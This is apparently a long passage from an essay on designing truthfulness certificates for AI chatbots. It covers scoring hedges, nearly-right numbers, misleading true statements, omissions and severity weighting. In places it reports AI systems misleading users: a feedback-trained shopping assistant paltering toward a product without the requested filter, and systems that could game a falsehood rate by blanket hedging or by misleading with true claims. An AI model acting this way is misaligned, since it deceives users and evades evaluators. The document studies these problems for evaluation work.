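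Duan and colleagues respond to mismatches like these by learning a separate table for each model, with the values that best predict whether its answers are correct. This may help a developer detect errors, but it would be a mistake in a certificate because users don't have the table. If a system's answers contain "certainly" when they have a 60 percent chance of being right, a custom table would score "certainly" as 60 percent and hide the overconfidence. The assessor should use the values that ordinary readers give to the words.

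### Blanket hedging

The easiest way to exploit an exemption for hedged claims is to hedge everything. Suppose three systems each make the same 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The first never hedges, the second begins every claim with "I think", and the third hedges only 100 claims, including 40 of the false ones. In the table, each hedge counts as 60 percent confidence, and exempt claims stay in the denominator.

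| Scoring rule | No hedges | "I think" on everything | Hedges on 100 doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the hedge | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Exempt hedged claims | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Count a hedged falsehood as half | 5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Average Brier cost | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.034 |

With the exemption, a system that fails a 1 percent limit can get a perfect record by hedging every claim, although its users are no better informed. Counting hedged falsehoods as half also ranks this blanket hedger above a system that hedges selectively. Only the Brier score puts the selective system first and the blanket hedger last, because it penalizes excessive doubt about the 950 true claims. Yona and colleagues would also reject the blanket hedger. They say that uniform hedging gives no signal, and want each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that answer. But an assessor who adds this condition has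 to measure that confidence for every hedged claim, for instance by sampling many more answers.

Evans and colleagues would also let a truthful system say anything, even if it is false, as long as the system is suitably unconfident and adds the right caveats. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They argue that evaluators can be wrong about settled questions, and that people need to hear alternative views to discover this. They recognise that a highly skilled deceiver might still mislead some users, and suggest requiring the system to state the consensus whenever it disagrees.

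They also separate unconfident claims from probabilistic ones. One can confidently claim, for example, that after all the relevant evidence, God is exactly 72 percent likely to exist. This implies that listeners have little reason to look further, and evaluators could call it negligent if the number were too high or too low. An unconfident claim encourages listeners to consult other sources, so lowering the confidence always makes a verdict of negligence less likely. The Brier score ignores this difference and gives "60 percent, but I haven't checked" the same score as "60 percent, after reading all the records."

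Evans and colleagues add an exception for probabilistic claims. Suppose the evaluators assign a claim a probability of 10 percent and the AI systems they use for comparison assign it 40 percent. A system that states 25 percent isn't negligent, because its figure is closer to the evaluators' than the comparison systems' figure is.

Evans and colleagues foresee that developers might surround every statement with caveats, as companies do with long terms of service. They argue that users would find constant caveats very irritating and would choose systems that use fewer. People who want a trustworthy system would also prefer fewer caveats, because a claim without caveats has to be closer to the truth to pass evaluation, and an occasional caveat shows which claims are unusually doubtful.

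Some evidence suggests that chatbots' training discourages caveats. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which learn from people's preferences and are then used to train chatbots. All of them scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer contained a hedge. In Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' study, human raters preferred the new method's varied hedges to an earlier method's often repetitive ones at least 95 percent of the time.

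This pressure also works against useful hedges. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment in which first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but left them less confident in the model and less willing to act on what it said. A developer who wants satisfied customers might remove those hedges too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, with no significant change for correct turns. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 hedges fell on correct turns and the effect on acceptance was not significant.

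None of these studies let people choose between a system that caveats everything and one that does so sparingly, so the prediction that users would reject the first remains untested. Even if users did reject long caveats, they might not mind a two-word hedge. A certificate that exempted hedged claims would give developers a new reason to add hedges, and an assessor shouldn't rely on users' irritation to prevent that.

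It seems safest to strip hedges before scoring claims for the headline falsehood rate, and to publish separately the share of false claims that were hedged and the share of true claims that were. These are 80 percent and 6.3 percent for the selective system above, and both are 100 percent for the blanket hedger. Buyers can then see whether a system hedges false claims more often than true ones, and the assessor doesn't have to decide what probability "I think" stands for. If a system states probabilities as numbers, the assessor can also report an average Brier score for those claims alone.

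## Scoring partly true and misleading statements

Statement 9 of the ibuprofen answer, "Stewart Adams discovered ibuprofen working alone", is unhedged, but neither "true" nor "false" describes it well. Statement 8, that millions of people take ibuprofen without trouble, is true but could mislead a user who takes lisinopril. An assessor needs rules for scoring both statements and two related cases.

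| Case | Example | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly right claim | "Mount Everest is 8,800 metres high." | It is 8,849 metres high |
| Compound claim with one false part | Statement 9 | Adams had colleagues |
| True claim that implies something false | Statement 8 | The user may conclude that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril |
| True claims in a misleading selection or order | "He took ibuprofen. His headache went away." | The headache went away before he took it |

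The assessor has to decide how much error makes a nearly right or compound claim false. A misleading answer can lead the reader to a false conclusion even if every claim in it is true.

### Numbers that are nearly right

Few people would call 8,800 metres a falsehood. An assessor can allow for such cases with a tolerance band, a range around the true value within which a number counts as correct.

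The band could be a percentage. With an allowance of 1 percent, any height for Everest between about 8,761 and 8,937 metres would pass. But the same allowance would be useless for dates. It would pass Statement 3, which puts ibuprofen's British launch in 1974 instead of 1969, an error of only 0.25 percent. A percentage allowance can also be dangerous where small differences matter. Healthy blood has a pH of about 7.4, and a value 5 percent lower, 7.03, would be a medical emergency. So the certificate would need separate bands for heights, dates, laboratory values and so on.

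A rounding rule needs fewer decisions. Under this rule, a number is correct if it equals the true value rounded to the same precision. Everest's height is 8,800 metres to the nearest hundred, so that claim passes. "8,840 metres" fails, because the height to the nearest ten is 8,850. Although 8,840 is closer to the truth than 8,800, a reader who sees the extra digit will expect more precision. Statement 3 also fails, because a year written in full is precise to the year.

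Some claims are explicitly approximate. Evans and colleagues give the example of "It will happen around 2pm", which has no sharp boundary between true and false. They suggest giving such a claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1. An assessor who needs a yes-or-no verdict could instead decide in advance that "around 2pm" covers, say, 1:45 to 2:15.

These choices can determine whether a system passes. Suppose that 5 of its 1,000 claims are false for reasons unrelated to numbers, and another 20 contain inexact numbers, 16 of which are correctly rounded. The falsehood rate is 2.5 percent if correctly rounded numbers count as false and 0.9 percent if they count as true.

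### Substantial truth

Bands don't work for a misspelt name or a loosely worded quotation. Defamation law handles such errors with the doctrine of substantial truth, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over articles by the journalist Janet Malcolm, which contained long quotations he denied saying. He argued that any deliberate change to a speaker's words, beyond correcting grammar or syntax, made a quotation false for the purposes of the case.

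The Court rejected this, because reporters who work from notes often have to reconstruct what someone said. It held that minor inaccuracies don't matter if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of the charge is true. A statement is false only if it would affect the reader's mind differently from the truth. But the Court rejected a lower court's more lenient rule, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's real words. One disputed passage quoted Masson as saying that two senior colleagues considered him an "intellectual gigolo". On tape, he had said he was thought "much too junior" for important analysts to be seen with him. The Court found that a jury could see a material difference between the two statements.

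Judges can disagree with ordinary readers about which errors are minor. A newspaper quoted a politician as saying "I hate the race" when the politician had said "I don't like the race". According to Middle Tennessee State University, a Michigan court held in 2001 that the two statements were close enough. *The Gist of It* (McCann and Chavez-Salinas, 2026) argues that the substantial truth doctrine can protect reports that are technically false and still damage someone's reputation. It discusses a lawsuit by a former student athlete who says that the *New York Times* falsely placed him at a fatal shooting. The newspaper's defence is that its reporting was substantially correct. The paper argues that courts should be stricter when an error makes someone look more guilty or blameworthy.

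An assessor could borrow the Court's test and ask whether replacing the claim with the exact truth would change what a reader believes about the subject. Under this test, "Stuart Adams" for "Stewart Adams" would not count as false if nobody could mistake who was meant. But the test requires a judgement about readers, so two assessors will agree less often than they would about rounding. It seems best to use the test only for errors that no band can cover, and to publish each use.

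### Measuring closeness to the truth

Philosophers have tried to find a general definition of closeness to the truth. Karl Popper proposed in the 1960s that one theory is closer than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory under this definition. The definition therefore couldn't serve its main purpose, which was to explain how science could progress from one false theory to a better one.

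Tichý favoured the simpler approach of listing the basic features of a situation and counting how many a description gets wrong. Suppose a patient has a headache, a fever and a cough. Answer A says that the patient has a fever and a cough but no headache, so it gets one feature wrong. Answer B says that the patient has none of the three, so it gets all three wrong.

| Question | Truth | Answer A | Answer B |
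|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a headache? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a fever? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a cough? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are headache and fever both present or both absent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are headache and cough both present or both absent? | Yes | No | Yes |

On the three symptoms, A makes one error and B makes three, so A is closer to the truth. Miller objects that this result depends on the language. Someone could describe the same patient by answering the headache question and the two "both" questions, since those answers determine whether the patient has a fever and a cough. In that language A makes three errors and B makes one, so B is closer.

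Defenders of counting fairly reply that "fever" is a more natural feature than "headache and fever both present or both absent", but the problem also arises with ordinary units. If the temperature is 10°C and a system says 11°C, the error is 10 percent. In Fahrenheit, the true value is 50 and the claim is 51.8, an error of 3.6 percent. If errors of up to 5 percent are allowed, the claim is false in Celsius and true in Fahrenheit. An assessor who uses percentages therefore has to specify the units, and for temperatures an allowance of a fixed number of degrees would be better.

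### Compound claims with one false part

Statement 9 says that Adams discovered ibuprofen, which is true, and that he worked alone, which is false. The assessor can count the whole statement as false, count it as half a falsehood, or split it and judge each part. If statements 3, 4 and 5 also count as false and nothing else is split, these methods give rates of 40 percent (4 of 10), 35 percent (3.5 of 10) and 36.4 percent (4 of 11), respectively.

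Evans and colleagues consider it natural to evaluate each part of a statement separately, reading it in the context of what came before. A certificate that already splits answers into claims can do this without a special rule. Half credit requires a further decision about how much each part counts, which the facts don't settle. It is unclear, for example, whether "working alone" is half of statement 9's content or a tenth.

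Partial scores have another weakness, which Evans and colleagues point out in discussing averages: many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. They suggest making the cost of a claim

cost = (1 − accuracy)^a,

where a is a number the evaluators choose. Suppose one system makes ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 each, and another makes nine perfectly accurate claims and one with an accuracy of 0. If a is 1, both systems have an average cost of 0.1. If a is 3, the first system's average falls to 0.001 while the second's stays at 0.1. This separates small inaccuracies from outright falsehoods, but the assessor has to defend the choice of a as well as every accuracy score.

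An assessor who splits a statement into separate claims has to keep the connection between them. "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure because it contains caffeine" states a true effect but gives a false reason for it, so the list of claims has to include both. The list also has to preserve the meaning of words such as "then", "despite" and "only".

### True statements that imply something false

The user asked whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, but statement 8 is about millions of other people. In work published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how such a statement can still convey an answer. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and orderly. If the literal meaning of a remark seems to fall short, they look for a further meaning that makes sense of it. Grice called this further meaning an implicature. In his best-known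 example, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy student and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The chatbot could have added, "but people who take lisinopril should ask a pharmacist first," whereas saying that ibuprofen does not affect blood pressure but can raise it would be a contradiction. As a rough test, the assessor can ask whether later words could withdraw the false part without contradicting the sentence. If they could, the system implied it rather than said it.

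In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul holds that misleading is not in general morally better than lying, though there are exceptions. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully says no. Saul argues that George's act is no better than if he had lied. She also thinks that a person's choice between lying and misleading can reveal something about their character.

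Saul still thinks the two are different, and that telling them apart requires a narrow idea of what a speaker says. She proposes that context adds to what is said only when the sentence would otherwise be neither true nor false. "Two tablets are enough" needs such an addition because it leaves out what they are enough for. Statement 8 needs none, so all that is said is that millions of people take ibuprofen without trouble, which is true.

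If Saul is right, an assessor can't justify leaving out misleading truths by calling them less serious than falsehoods, and would need a practical reason instead.

### Counting what was said or the impression left

The practical case for counting only what the system said, as Evans and colleagues' narrow truthfulness does, is strong. People disagree a great deal about what is misleading, so verdicts on it are hard to reproduce. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had ten people judge each chatbot answer in 30 scenarios for paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Their chance-corrected agreement score was only 0.11.

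Automated judges don't remove the problem. Liang and colleagues' AI judge matched the majority's verdict on paltering in 70 percent of scenarios. It matched every time in the easy scenarios, where at least 80 percent of people agreed. When the researchers showed the judge's reasoning to other participants, 92 percent of individual responses agreed with it, though they acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced people.

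Models also seem to make systematic errors about implied meaning. In *DRInQ* (2026), a test of conversational implicature, models often chose interpretations that were possible but required assumptions human listeners don't usually make. They sometimes focused on a negative detail and chose too harsh a reading. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were worse than people at recognising implicatures and at noticing when later words cancelled them. A judge that made unusual assumptions would label some answers misleading when they weren't, and a judge that missed cancellations would ignore caveats that corrected a misleading implication.

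The argument for counting the impression is that it is what affects people. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken this approach to deceptive business practices since its 1983 policy statement. It looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, so it can act against a company that said nothing false. As the FTC summarised in the Federal Register (2016), the test is whether reasonable consumers would probably be misled about something that matters to their decisions. For advertisements, it considers the "net impression", so a true statement doesn't excuse a false impression from the whole.

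Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest why the impression matters for chatbots too. The experiments used small Llama models as shopping assistants with product information the customer couldn't see. Before training with human feedback, one assistant identified the vacuum cleaners with the HEPA filter a customer had asked for. After training, it recommended a cheaper one without the filter as an option that "may meet" the requirement, and praised its price and design.

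The researchers then estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their purchases. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm, with losses of 0.49 and 0.58 on the researchers' scale. Afterwards, the loss was 0.89 from paltering and 0.53 from unverified claims. These were small models trained to please customers immediately, and an AI judge of uncertain quality assigned the labels. Still, the result fits the worry that if a certificate's assessor penalises only false statements, a developer who rewards sales or satisfaction may end up with a system that misleads with true ones.

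Existing tests would probably miss this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 tested for fabricated content, but nine tested for omissions. Three touched on technically true statements that mislead, and none made them its main subject. Shi and colleagues explain that testing for omissions requires deciding what the system should have said, and testing for misleading truths requires judging what readers would infer.

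Both judgements become harder when the subject is political. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with certain state laws would risk deceiving consumers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A private assessor doesn't have the FTC's powers but may face the same suspicion, and can more easily defend a verdict on whether a date is correct than one on the impression a statement gives.

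### Weighting the possible readings

Evans and colleagues propose a partial compromise for ambiguous statements, which is to score each reading and weight it by how likely listeners are to adopt it. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means highest but false if it means largest in volume. If 90 percent of listeners think of height, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. To make the weights more precise, they suggest asking how likely listeners think the system would be to say it meant a given reading if asked to clarify.

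An assessor could try the same method on statement 8. If 30 percent of readers took it as a remark about other people (scored 1) and 70 percent took it to mean that ibuprofen was safe for them (scored 0.1), it would score 0.37, below a threshold of 0.5. But Evans and colleagues designed the method for ambiguous statements, and statement 8 isn't ambiguous. A reader who believes that ibuprofen is safe for them has usually understood the literal meaning as well. Averaging the two scores lets the true meaning partly offset the false one, even though the reader believes both.

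The weights also depend on the reader. A pharmacist would know that other people's experience is weak evidence about someone on lisinopril. The assessor would have to measure the weights by surveying a panel of people like the system's users about every doubtful statement. This may be feasible for a few hundred statements but not for tens of thousands.

### Follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues would rather use conversation to expose misleading answers. A user who suspects something is missing can ask whether a day of their own research would lead them to a different view. The system then has to reveal the problem, refuse to answer, or make a false statement that an evaluator can count. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification, because it uses a system's reliability on direct questions to check its other answers.

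They also imagine an independent firm of "AI Auditors" that judges whether conversations are misleading. If the firm had a long public record, users could ask a system whether the auditors would judge its last three minutes of conversation misleading. That question would often have one clearly true answer, because the record would show what the firm considers misleading. "Is that everything you know about the topic?" is hard to check, because the answer depends on what is inside the system.

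In the ibuprofen case, the user could ask, "Would a pharmacist warn someone on lisinopril about ibuprofen?" If the system answers yes, the user learns about the interaction; otherwise, the system has stated a plain falsehood. But the method depends on users thinking to ask, and someone reassured by statement 8 has little reason to.

An assessor can use follow-up questions to find relevant facts that an answer left out. Evans and colleagues suggest training a program to question a system after it makes a mistake, then checking that the system never lies to defend the mistake. The assessor could ask similar questions after a random sample of answers and record how often the replies reveal something that would have changed the user's conclusion. The result would show how readily a system corrects a false impression when asked, but not how many users leave with one, since most conversations contain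 no such question.

### Deception built from true parts

Checking an answer claim by claim can miss a false impression. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 source texts from television transcripts and books, each with a correct summary. For each summary, a language model listed the events in order and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary, adding one event at a time as though they had happened in the shuffled order. In one illustration, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. When the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, and Amy seems partly to blame.

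Two people checked a sample of 200 shuffled summaries. They found that shuffling had changed the meaning of at least 96 percent at every level of difficulty and had kept the events intact in nearly all of them.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan then measured how well automatic checkers could tell the correct summaries from the shuffled ones. Their score was the percent chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen shuffled one, so a checker that guesses would score 50.

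| Checker | What it examines | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single facts | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Single facts and the order of events | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, although it used the same GPT-4o-mini model that scored 64.2 when given the whole text. The judges were small or older models, and a current one would probably do better with the whole text. But a better model wouldn't help FActScore, because none of the facts it checks includes the order of events.

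DoveScore, Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own method, separates events from descriptive facts and checks both. It also compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source. The formula is

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where α is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and O is the share of pairs of events in the right order. Suppose an answer has ten facts, all correct, of which eight are events. If half the pairs of events are in the wrong order, DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. FActScore would be 1. DoveScore's lead over a model that reads the whole text was only about one point, though, and it checks one kind of misleading arrangement.

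Some of the shuffled summaries arguably state a falsehood. According to Grice, listeners expect speakers to be orderly, so a reader takes "He took ibuprofen. His headache went away" as a sequence even without the word "then". If a summary does contain "then" or "after that", it states the false order, and a good list of its claims would include it. An assessor can therefore catch part of this deception without judging impressions, by extracting claims about order and cause as well as single facts.

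Selection is harder to check because nothing in the text is wrong. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), researchers had a model remove the most important information from each answer, which cut the average number of claims on open-ended questions from 29 to 20. If the remaining claims are all true, the falsehood rate is zero, however badly the user needed the missing information. AI systems, like human readers, can fill in gaps for themselves. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues found that 12 of 14 models accepted rumours more than 65 percent of the time after reading truthful posts that suggested the rumours but didn't establish them.

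### Missing caveats in ordinary answers

An omission can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

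Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive questions. But rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several chatbots gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

Prescription charges show why such answers are hard to score. Many adults in England pay for prescriptions, which are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. "Adults in the UK usually have to pay for prescriptions" is therefore false in three of the four nations, while the truth of "You usually have to pay for prescriptions" depends on where the user lives. About 84 percent of the UK's people live in England, so weighting the readings by population would give the second sentence a score of about 0.84. Despite that high score, the sentence could lead someone in Cardiff to put off collecting a free medicine.

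The assessor can handle many of these answers in the main count by writing out each claim's scope before checking it. If the user has mentioned living in Wales, "you" means someone in Wales and the claim is false. If the question is about the UK in general, an answer without a caveat is a claim about all four nations, so it is also false. When the context leaves the scope open, the assessor still has to decide whether the missing caveat made the answer misleading.

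This still requires a limit on what a system has to mention, since no answer can include everything. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exempts answers that merely abbreviate, leave out irrelevant details or protect private information. It also exempts honest mistakes, because it covers only attempts to deceive. An assessor interested in users' beliefs should keep the exemption for irrelevant details but not the one for honest mistakes, since an accidental omission misleads users as much as a deliberate one.

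### A separate rate or a single count

One option is to judge whole responses and publish a misleadingness rate beside the falsehood rate. To make the verdicts more repeatable, the assessor could have several readers who know the question but not the facts each write down what they would believe about it after reading the response, instead of asking people whether the response is misleading. A different group would check those beliefs against the reference standard. The response would count as misleading if most readers had formed the same false belief and no false statement in the response accounted for it. Evans and colleagues similarly recommend separating interpretation from evaluation, partly because this may make evaluators more consistent. The method would need a trial first, since readers may disagree about their conclusions as much as Liang and colleagues' participants did about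 paltering.

The other option is to include false impressions in the main count. A user may prefer this because one number then covers both false statements and false impressions. In a rate per claim, each response would contribute one extra claim, the main conclusion a reader would draw, whether true or false. For the ibuprofen answer, with statement 9 split, this adds the false conclusion that someone on lisinopril can take ibuprofen freely, and the rate rises from 4 of 11 to 5 of 12, or 41.7 percent. But statement 4 had already encouraged that conclusion, so the assessor would count much of the same error twice.

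A single count also doesn't show which problem a system has. If one system makes false claims in 10 of 1,000 responses and misleads with true claims in another 40, and a second system makes false claims in 40 and misleads with true claims in another 10, both have a combined rate of 5 percent, but a developer would need to fix different things in each. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) reports that experts marked 37.2 percent of responses about the environmental impact of products as containing incorrect or misleading information. Reviewers reported that an accurate answer could receive this label because of its explanation or formatting, so the figure doesn't show how many answers were false.

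The separate misleadingness rate seems better for a general-purpose chatbot, because disputes about impressions then don't affect the falsehood rate. Advice remains an exception, since the specific fact it implies already belongs in the main count. The misleadingness rate should have its own limit, even if it is loose at first. Otherwise, a developer could meet the certificate's terms by replacing false statements with true ones that leave users with the same false beliefs.

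## Weighting falsehoods by severity and materiality

The main count gives statement 3 of the ibuprofen answer, which dates the drug's British launch five years too late, the same weight as statement 4, which denies that ibuprofen affects blood pressure. Few people taking lisinopril would consider these errors equally bad. "Bad" could mean that a claim is far from the truth, that it would harm someone who relied on it (severity), or that it would change what a reasonable user believes or decides on the matter they asked about (materiality). The table rates both statements on each scale, along with three invented claims whose ratings differ from scale to scale.

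| False claim | Distance from the truth | Severity | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 3: ibuprofen first went on sale in Britain in 1974 | Small: five years | Almost none | Low: the user still learns where the drug came from |
| Statement 4: ibuprofen does not affect blood pressure | Large: it can raise it | High: regular use could injure the kidneys | High: it bears on whether to take the drug |
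| "Low tide is at 3:20", to someone planning to walk to an island, when it is at 2:30 | Small: 50 minutes | High: the walker could drown | High: it decides when to set out |
| "There are nine planets", to someone who asked how many there are | Small: one planet | Almost none | High: it is the answer |
| "Bleach cleans better mixed with ammonia", in an answer about who invented bleach | Large: the mixture gives off toxic gas | High: the user could inhale it | Low: the question was about history |

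An assessor who considered only distance from the truth would treat the wrong tide time as a small error. One who considered only materiality would excuse the advice about bleach, and one who considered only severity would treat the answer "nine planets" as trivial, although it gets the whole question wrong.

### Distance from the truth

Evans and colleagues' formula for penalizing a claim, (1 − accuracy)^a, measures distance from the truth. Suppose one system tells ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, and another tells one lie with an accuracy of 0. If a is 1, the half-truths' total penalty is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the lie's penalty is 1. If a is 4, the half-truths' total falls to 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625, and the lie's penalty is still 1. The penalty for one lie equals the penalty for 2^a half-truths, so raising a from 1 to 4 makes a lie count as much as 16 half-truths instead of two.

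Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise steeply in this way. They think there is a stronger case for penalising claims that any well-informed person would call obviously far from the truth than for penalising small deviations. They also think that avoiding such claims would prevent much of the harm from AI lies, and that this should be feasible because a system that is unsure can decline to answer or express uncertainty.

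However, the formula doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. In the earlier example of accuracy scores, the evaluators gave statement 3, the wrong date, a score of 0.02 and statement 4, the wrong medical claim, a score of 0.05. With a = 4, the penalty is 0.92 for the date and 0.81 for the medical claim, and the date's penalty is larger for any positive value of a. For clear claims like these, the accuracy score is the evaluators' probability that the claim is true. The date gets the larger penalty because the evaluators are slightly surer that it is wrong, regardless of how much either error matters.

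An assessor could still use the formula for approximate or partly true claims, but severity and materiality need scales of their own.

### Materiality in securities law and auditing

American courts have spent decades deciding which false or missing statements matter to investors. They take their definition of materiality from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and placed five nominees on its board. The board then approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National, and both companies recommended the sale to TSC's shareholders. Northway, one of those shareholders, sued, complaining that the documents sent to shareholders left out facts about National's control of TSC and about whether the terms were good.

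A lower court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies that feared lawsuits would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact did not need to have changed anyone's vote, but it had to be likely to carry real weight in the decision.

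In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court applied this test to false statements. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger before agreeing to one. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. Basic argued for a fixed rule under which merger talks become material only when the companies agree on price and structure. The Court accepted that a fixed rule is easier to follow, but said that any rule based on a single fact will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others. For events that may never happen, it preferred to weigh both the event's probability and its magnitude. It also said that a false statement does not create liability if the misrepresented fact is insignificant.

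The Court refused another fixed rule in 2011, in a case about reports that linked a cold remedy to loss of smell. *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that investors had to show that a reasonable investor would have found the undisclosed evidence significant in the ordinary sense, but did not have to allege that it was statistically significant.

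Weighing the probability of harm against its magnitude suits statement 4. Of the people who believe the statement, few will injure their kidneys, but a small chance of a serious injury can matter more than the certainty of getting a date wrong.

Courts can spend months on one statement, whereas an assessor may have to grade hundreds. Financial auditors also check many items, and they set a threshold before they begin. Under international auditing standards, a misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence decisions people make using the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5 percent of profit before tax, which is £1 million for a company with a profit of £20 million. They then work to a lower figure, perhaps £750,000, to leave room for errors they don't find. They also keep a running total of small errors, because ten overstatements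 of £150,000 each add up to £1.5 million, which is material.

The percentage size of a misstatement in a company's accounts is only a starting point for judging whether it is material, and in 1999 staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on it alone. A small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment.

An assessor could likewise fix the thresholds before testing and list some kinds of error, such as wrong doses, that always count as serious. Adding up small errors, as auditors do, works less well for a language model. Errors in a company's accounts combine into one wrong profit figure, but a hundred wrong dates given to a hundred users don't add up to a serious error for any of them. They still make the system less useful, so a certificate needs a limit on minor falsehoods too.

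### Grades in translation, medicine and news

Translation companies grade errors with a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A reviewer marks every error in a translation and records its type, such as mistranslation or spelling, and its severity. A minor error doesn't stop readers from understanding or using the text. A major error seriously hinders them, and a critical one makes the text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm. The usual penalties are 1, 5 and 25 points, and the reviewer divides the total by the number of words. A 1,000-word leaflet with eight minor errors and two major ones has 18 points. One critical error, such as a wrong dose, would raise the total to 43. A customer can also decide in advance that a translation with any critical error fails, whatever its total.

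Google's translation researchers have used a variant that gives 0.1 penalty points to a small punctuation error and 25 to a passage too garbled to count as a translation. The worst error therefore counts 250 times as much as the mildest, compared with 25 times in the usual scheme. Reviewers often disagree about which errors a passage contains and how serious they are, so the score for a single passage is unreliable. Totals over many passages are more dependable.

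A certificate for medical uses might borrow from Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. Abridge sells software that turns doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. It judges how well the conversation supports each claim in a note, on a five-step scale from "directly supported" to "contradiction". If the conversation doesn't directly support a claim, Abridge also grades the claim's severity.

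| Grade | What most clinicians would agree on if nobody corrected the claim |
|---|---|
| Major | It would most likely affect care badly, or has a non-trivial chance of leading to substantial harm |
| Moderate | It could plausibly affect care badly, but is unlikely to lead to substantial harm |
| Minimal | It would have little or no effect on care |

Judging support separately from severity prevents a common confusion. If a doctor and patient discussed only metformin and blood sugar tests, mentioning diabetes in the note is a reasonable inference, even though neither of them said the word. If the patient complained of chest pain, a note that the patient denies it contradicts the conversation and affects care.

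Abridge treats errors as more severe if they are hard to notice, and gives the example of a slightly wrong dose. An error can therefore be more severe because it is closer to the truth. A doctor would probably notice a dose a thousand times too high but might sign a note with twice the correct dose. The same may be true of chatbot users, who often know less about the subject than a doctor reading a note and so will miss more errors.

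These definitions depend on whether "most clinicians would agree", but Abridge doesn't report how often clinicians do agree. In its own test, its software caught 97 percent of unsupported claims and GPT-4o caught 82 percent. Abridge doesn't report results by grade, though a hospital would want to know how many of the 3 percent its software missed were major.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, applied a similar threshold to news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 common questions about the news. They rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it distinguished opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. An answer had "some issues" with accuracy if its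 errors would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" if they could.

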